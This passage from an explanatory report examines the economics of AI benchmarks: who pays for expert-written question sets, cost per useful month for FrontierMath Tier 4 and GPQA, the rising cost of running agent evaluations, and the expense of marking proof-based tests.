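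Suppose another round of expert checks costs $50,000 and is worth $200,000 to everyone who relies on the scores. Society would gain a net $150,000 if somebody paid for it. But an organiser who captures 20% of the value receives only $40,000, less than the checks cost, so they don't happen. Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should help pay for question sets, managed by people independent of the AI companies.

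The conclusion follows from setting α below 1, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured α. A buyer can raise its share by restricting access, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. This gives the buyer a stronger reason to pay, but outsiders then have more reason to distrust the scores.

Private funders can also gain from a test in ways that don't benefit society. Mercor's APEX, for example, advertises the kind of expert work that Mercor sells, and a developer may prefer a test that emphasises subjects in which its own models do well. Esposito and Zhang account for this later in their analysis and argue that the market produces too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. The amount of private money may therefore be less of a problem than the kind of tests it pays for.

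One proposal is to keep the questions secret but publish how the organisers choose experts, write questions, test for leaks and retire old material. Published questions help other researchers reproduce a score, but they also help developers train for the test. Publishing the procedures instead makes it easier to hold organisers to account without that risk.

### Epoch's reply to the pessimists

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, accept that tests are getting more expensive. They argue that good tests are also becoming more valuable, because as AI systems become more powerful, it matters more to know what they can do and which is best. Adamczewski points out that if every existing test were saturated, a team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable.

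Burnham suggests judging the budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He puts the leading companies' annual budgets for developing AI in the tens of billions of dollars. The $420,000 for Tier 4 is about 0.004% of even $10 billion, so by this measure the industry could afford many more such sets.

The people writing the tests don't have those billions, though. A nonprofit that depends on grants may struggle to raise $420,000 even if the whole industry would benefit. If the AI companies pay instead, they become customers of the organisation that is supposed to test them. So the money exists, but that doesn't resolve Esposito and Zhang's argument about who has a reason to spend it.

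Burnham recommends releasing a small trial set first, so that the organisers can drop the project before paying for the rest if models solve it. A trial of five Tier 4 problems would have put $37,500 in rewards at risk instead of $375,000. But a trial can only test the models that exist at the time. Tier 4 would have passed easily, since the best score at its release was about 5%, yet it lasted only 14 months. A trial also comes too late to save much if the organisers need six months to build the software for the first task, as Burnham acknowledges.

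Burnham goes further and argues that a set can be worthwhile even if models score 100% on the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measured result. Adamczewski's project, MirrorCode, was nearly an example. In it, models have to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models had solved many of the early tasks before the set was ready. One was to rebuild a text-formatting program with about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

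Cost per useful month counts only the months in which a set can rank frontier models, so it is infinite for such tasks. It leaves out what people learn when models solve them. Learning that a model can do weeks of precisely specified programming helps anyone deciding how to use it. Even the last Tier 4 problem to be solved provided some information of this kind. Its writer, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

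The argument is weaker for buyers who need to compare models regularly, because they then have to pay for another set.

AI can also help build the tests. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that it roughly doubles his speed, though he noted that people are bad at estimating this. His guess is mainly about technical work. Burnham describes the help as moderate for Epoch's set of unsolved mathematics problems, because the hardest part is thinking of a suitable problem and models aren't good at that.

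Finishing a question set sooner lowers its cost per useful month, even if the fees don't fall. If Tier 4 had taken six months to build and AI had cut that to three, it could have come out in April 2025 and stayed useful for 17 months instead of 14. The cost per useful month would have fallen from $30,000 to about $24,700. If AI had doubled the speed of only half the work, building would have taken four and a half months, and the cost per useful month would have been about $27,100.

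GPQA is Burnham's main evidence that careful, expensive work can keep a test useful for longer. OpenAI's o1 saturated some mathematics tests as soon as it came out. Its score on GPQA also rose sharply, but stayed low enough for the set to remain useful for about another year. Burnham credits the effort that went into the questions, though the subject may have mattered too, since reasoning models improved especially quickly at mathematics.

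### When running the test costs more than writing it

Organisers pay once for a question to be written, but somebody has to pay to run the test each time a new model takes it. Running it costs little for short questions but can cost a great deal for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles the costs of running evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at tasks at $1.84 each. The total is a third of GPQA's budget, but other people had already written the benchmarks. If each had cost as much as GPQA, writing them would have cost $1.08 million, or 27 times the cost of running them.

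Running a test can cost as much as commissioning its questions when evaluators test many systems or repeat each test. Repetition matters because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate was 60% on a single attempt but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

The table shows how many systems an evaluator could test before the bill matched GPQA's $120,000.

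| Test | Cost of testing one system | Systems tested for $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one run | $494 | 243 |
| The same, eight runs | $3,951 | 30 |
| PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 | 12 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, within its standard budget | $20,000 | 6 |

Suppose a question set costs $120,000 to write and stays useful for a year. If an evaluator tests two new systems a month at PaperBench's price, running the set for that year costs $228,000, nearly twice as much as writing it. Each useful month then costs $29,000, compared with $10,000 for writing alone. Writing fewer questions would reduce both costs but make the scores less precise.

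Testing the newest models can remain expensive even as computing gets cheaper. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A $20,000 run would cost at most about $2,200 a year later with a model of the same ability. But evaluators want to test the newest models, which often do better the more computing they use. Cottier expects thorough testing of these models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

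Evaluators can also run only some of the questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%. This fits Esposito and Zhang's claim that a small part of a set provides most of the information. But the researchers chose those 100 questions using the results of models that had already taken the test, so this doesn't mean that the organisers could have bought only those questions. The savings are much smaller for agents. Running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the rankings much.

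Marking answers can cost far more than running the models or writing the questions. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research mathematics problems that required written proofs. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten cost $36, down from $117 for OpenAI's model in the previous round. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to mark the answers. If each worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour, marking would have cost $48,000, or about $9,600 per system, which is more than 260 times the cost of running GPT-6 Astra.
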